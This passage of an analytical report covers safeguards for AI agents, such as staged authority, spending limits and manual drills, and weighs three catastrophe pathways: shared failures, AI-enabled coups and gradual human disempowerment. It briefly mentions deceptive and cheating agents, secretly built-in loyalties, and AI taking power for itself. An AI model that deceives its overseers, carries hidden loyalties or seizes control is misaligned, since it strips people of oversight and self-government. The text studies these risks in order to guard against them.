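*Staged authority* takes a lot of staff time at first, because people check everything the agent proposes. If an agent proposes 600 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the company needs 20 hours of staff time a day. As the agent earns the right to do routine tasks alone, staff spend less time checking, but they also have a chance to catch fewer mistakes. When the supplier replaces the model, the company should move the agent back a stage until staff have tested the new version.

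*Action limits* are cheap and work at any hour, but they need to cover totals as well as single actions. An agent that may pay up to $500 without approval could still spend $500,000 in a day by making 1,000 payments. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after 40 such payments and give staff time to investigate.

*Manual drills* are harder to justify, because the cost is certain and the benefit comes only when something fails. Suppose a retailer's staff take over ordering from the agent for one day a month, and the retailer earns $2,000 less on each of those days. The drills cost $24,000 a year. If a day without the agent would cost the retailer $100,000 with an unpractised team and $40,000 with a practised one, the drills pay for themselves with about 10 hours of outage a year. A hospital or grid operator could justify drills at a much lower rate of failure, because its losses include lives.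 It could also use a simulator for situations too dangerous to practise on patients or live equipment.

A *tested fallback* can take over faster than people can, but staff still have to know when to start it and whether its results make sense. They should test it by switching the real work to it on a quiet day, because a paper exercise wouldn't reveal problems such as out-of-date stock figures or a password known only to someone who has left.

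None of these safeguards lets people change the system's goal. To do that, the organisation needs access to the objective, a contract that lets it make changes without waiting for the supplier, and staff who understand what a change will do. It also has to decide who may make the change. If any engineer can alter a grid agent's objective at night, a mistake could spread to every power station before morning, but if five executives must agree first, the agent may pursue the wrong goal for days. A sensible compromise would let the control room make the agent more cautious at once, for example by having it keep more power in reserve, and require a second approval for any change that relaxed a limit.

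## Could concentrated control by agents lead to a catastrophe?

A grid agent that pursued the wrong goal for a few days could cause blackouts and large bills, but this would fall far short of a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. None of the outages or cheating agents described so far comes close to either.

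Researchers worry that concentrated control could cause a catastrophe in three ways. One failure could stop several essential services at once, a small group could use agents to take power, or people could gradually lose their influence without anybody taking it from them. The argument for each depends on several premises and fails if any of them is false. We have no past cases from which to calculate a probability, so examining the evidence for each premise is more useful.

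### One failure, many services

1. Several essential services, such as electricity, water and payments, rely on the same agents or the same supplier.
2. One fault stops all of these services, or makes them all act wrongly, at the same time.
3. The operators can't run the services without the agents.
4. The services stay down long enough to cause deaths on a huge scale.

Shared suppliers are already common in cloud computing, where three companies dominate the market. But nobody has shown that essential services share AI agents in the same way. New York's utilities, for example, still use AI for much more modest tasks than running a grid.

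There is strong evidence that one fault can stop many organisations, as happened in the AWS outage of October 2025. Engineers could still repair that fault by hand, which is somewhat reassuring. But it is uncertain whether they could do so after years of leaving such work to agents, since even the studies of doctors have had mixed results on whether people lose skills when they use AI.

Any prediction of deaths on a huge scale is an extrapolation. The AWS disruption lasted less than 15 hours. If a region's hospitals had enough generator fuel for four days, they would get through a 15-hour power cut. In a two-week cut they would need deliveries, and the fuel company might be unable to take orders or payments because the same fault had stopped the phones and banks. A controller that damaged equipment, instead of just stopping, could cause a cut that long, though nobody has reported an AI agent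 doing this.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower version, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. But people also learn from smaller disruptions, as AWS did when it planned new limits on its automatic systems after the outage. Repairs carry risks too, as the NSA's network failure showed.

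### Taking power with fewer people

Coup leaders and dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse to help. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group do without them. The argument has four premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

1. *Taking power illegally requires the cooperation of many people.* History supports this well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those forces can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government.
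2. *Agents become able to do most of those people's work.* This is an extrapolation. Agents already do some office and software work, but none has replaced an army, a police force or a civil service.
3. *A small group controls the agents.* Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy AI that is loyal only to them, somebody could secretly build a loyalty into AI that others use, or one group could have capabilities that nobody else has. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a few people can decide who may use a leading model, but it is a long way from that to a coup.
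4. *Nobody stops the group in time.* This depends on the country's courts, armed forces, press and public. Routine monitoring could have caught the deceptive agents in METR's collection of incidents, but the companies in those cases wanted to catch them. In a coup, the people in charge of the monitoring might be the plotters.

A plot that needs fewer people gives fewer people the chance to stop it. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If it needs only 20 because agents do the rest of the work, the chance is 82%. These numbers are invented, and real people don't decide independently, since plotters choose helpers they trust and one refusal can encourage others.

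The danger depends on who can change the agents' goals, and it doesn't require central computation or a single supplier. An army could buy a thousand separate agents from ten companies and put them under one general. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI to seize power, and to build AI systems that follow those rules whoever gives the order. They want outsiders to check systems for hidden loyalties, and several parties to have access to the strongest capabilities. These measures must be in place early, because a government that already had loyal agents could ignore them.

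A commenter in the report's LessWrong discussion argues that an attempted coup would also make it easier for AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their agents to carry out the takeover, and they couldn't easily use people to control those agents at the same time. But if the agents did hand power to the plotters, that would be evidence that the agents followed instructions, though the outcome would still be bad for everyone else.

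### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if nobody plotted against them and every agent did the task it was given.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on human work.
2. AI replaces most of that work, because companies and governments that use it outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions that depend less on people respond less to what people want.
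4. The economy, the state and culture weaken one another's protections instead of correcting one another.
5. People eventually have too little influence to reverse the change.

Companies need customers who earn wages, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people even more than voting does, though the protection is hard to notice because nobody has lived without it.

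The claim that AI will replace most human work is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete in almost every kind of mental work, including whatever people might move on to. They identify several reasons besides ability and price for companies to choose AI over people. A company can copy an AI worker at once but has to train a human one for years. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and follow safety rules for them, while few similar requirements apply to AI. And if people stop learning skills because they expect AI to take over, companies will have even more reason to use it.

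The main evidence that institutions would become less responsive comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get their income largely from sources such as oil instead of taxes. These governments tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so strong institutions can apparently survive a change in the source of government income.

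The loss of protection in one area could spread to the others. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, with $80 billion coming from workers and $5 billion from AI companies. Agents then replace most workers, and the government now collects $20 billion from workers and $65 billion from AI companies. It pays everybody a generous allowance, so nobody is poorer.

- *Economic influence.* A general strike once threatened most of the government's income and now threatens a fifth of it. The AI companies can threaten far more by moving abroad.
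- *Political influence.* Citizens depend on the government for their allowance, while the government depends much less on them. Officials risk less by ignoring voters or restricting protests.
- *Cultural influence.* People get much of their news, entertainment and companionship from agents, and the companies that supply those agents can use them to make the new arrangement seem natural or desirable.

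A state allowance solves the economic problem by making people rely more on the state, just when the state has less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Giving the state power to regulate what agents tell people would have a similar drawback, because officials could use that power to protect themselves.

Economic growth could hide people's loss of influence. Suppose people's income is $60 out of every $100 in the economy. If the economy grew twentyfold and their income tripled, they would have $180 out of $2,000. They would be much richer, but their share would have fallen from 60% to 9%, and they would have less influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In the worse case, *absolute disempowerment*, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

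Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a small example of culture spreading through machines. In early 2023, it sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and developers learned to suppress the character. The example therefore supports the claim that AI can reproduce culture, but it is only weak evidence that people will lose control of it.

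The claim that people couldn't reverse the change is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, which would at least help people notice a change while they could still act. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would people let it happen?

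Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose jobs or political influence also organise, strike, vote and pass laws, and such conflicts have changed how societies used new technology. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

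Beliefs about AI also affect what happens. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A prediction of disempowerment might instead make it less likely, by provoking people to resist. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that people might try to use the state or public opinion to protect themselves, but expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence both. The tobacco industry similarly spent decades using its money to shape policy and attitudes to smoking. They also argue that any country that held back would fear falling behind its rivals.

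The tobacco case supports both sides, however, because the industry delayed controls for a long time but many governments eventually imposed them. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a persuasive argument that people would resist losing power, but it doesn't show that they would win in time. The conflict itself could also do serious damage, and Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe.

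### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, with people and organisations still in control. Developers first have to turn new methods into useful products, then people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. A more capable model doesn't remove these delays. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

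In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI does good or harm only once somebody deploys it, which gives companies, professions and regulators many chances to intervene. They cite a survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device rules all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to AI.

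Slow adoption is a strong objection to gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to take over work across the whole economy. It is a weaker objection to the danger of a coup, because the plotters might need agents in only a few places, such as the army and the security services. It also does little to rule out a shared failure, since the failure of one component can be enough if many services rely on it.

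Competition and law also protect people in some cases but not others. Rival suppliers make it harder for one company to control everybody's agents, although lock-in limits this protection. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into replacing people. Courts and regulators can restrain a company that abuses its position, unless the group seeking power controls them.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that slow early effects don't show that AI will keep following the pattern of earlier technologies, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is also gradual, so slow change doesn't refute it. Slow change does give people time to respond, so the disagreement is about whether they will.

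In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

### Adoption in 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the prediction that organisations will change slowly. Access to AI has spread very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access from use. They pointed out in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first of them. BCG's 2026 findings on supply chain planning and those of Reid and colleagues on coordination among agents also suggest slow change. Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is "boring", though he was giving an opinion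 in a talk to historians and had not measured adoption.

AI research is changing much faster. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided doubled between March and October. AI that greatly speeds up its own development could undermine forecasts based on past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near this *recursive self-improvement*, but conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurred, in *What will be left for us to work on?*

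In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a research team, but agents could still speed up a team's work by doing only the routine parts. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

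Rapid progress in the laboratory wouldn't remove every delay outside it. AI might design a drug in a day, but trials on patients would still take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to find ways to shorten such delays safely, and think that critics too often treat them as fixed. The same reforms could also weaken a constraint on AI if they removed human checks along with the paperwork.

More data on adoption may not settle the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, expects breakthroughs to spread quickly enough that nobody keeps a decisive lead.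 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible, stresses that an existential failure would leave no second chance. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the arguments above about catastrophe divide in much the same way.

### Few developers or many?

People who worry about catastrophe also disagree about how many organisations should develop the most capable AI. If there were only three, inspectors could examine each closely, and each might feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly. Grey and Segerie list races to release models among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk. But three developers would have enormous power, and a flaw in one of their models could affect a third of the world's agents.

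*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), an essay on computer scientist Andy Konwinski's website, argues that safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The essay proposes an open research centre with the resources to compete with the leading companies. The argument is good where people can learn from a failure and try again, but weaker for a mistake that nobody could undo.

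The safest number of developers depends partly on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of acting recklessly in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is reckless is about 6% with three developers and about 64% with 50. If a single reckless release could cause a catastrophe, fewer developers would be safer. If the danger came from controlling a large share of the world's agents, 50 would be safer, because with equal shares each would control 2% of them instead of a third. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the effect of competition on risk-taking. Fifty developers might each take more risks than three would, although competition between two rivals can be as intense as competition among ten.

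Restricting AI to a few developers would also be difficult now. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that efforts to stop AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. It argues for resilience, which spreads defences across society, but admits that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Resilience would help most against outages and attacks, and less against a coup by people who already controlled the government.

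Control can be concentrated even when there are many developers. Fifty developers could all depend on three cloud companies, or sell their agents to one ministry. *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises an argument by the writer Alex Chalmers that decentralisation works only within a framework that coordinates the parties, sets boundaries and can step in when something goes wrong. A small number of developers could also be safer if independent bodies had to approve changes to their models' goals.

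Both arrangements therefore need an overseer, but the overseer can itself become a source of concentrated control. A government that could inspect three developers and stop a dangerous release would make an accident less likely. If it could also secretly order all three to change their models, its leaders would have the kind of control that Davidson and colleagues fear. Inspectors could be allowed to halt a release but not to rewrite a model's goals, and courts and the legislature could review their decisions. Those limits would slow the overseer in an emergency, but they would also prevent a small group from taking control of every developer by capturing one office.
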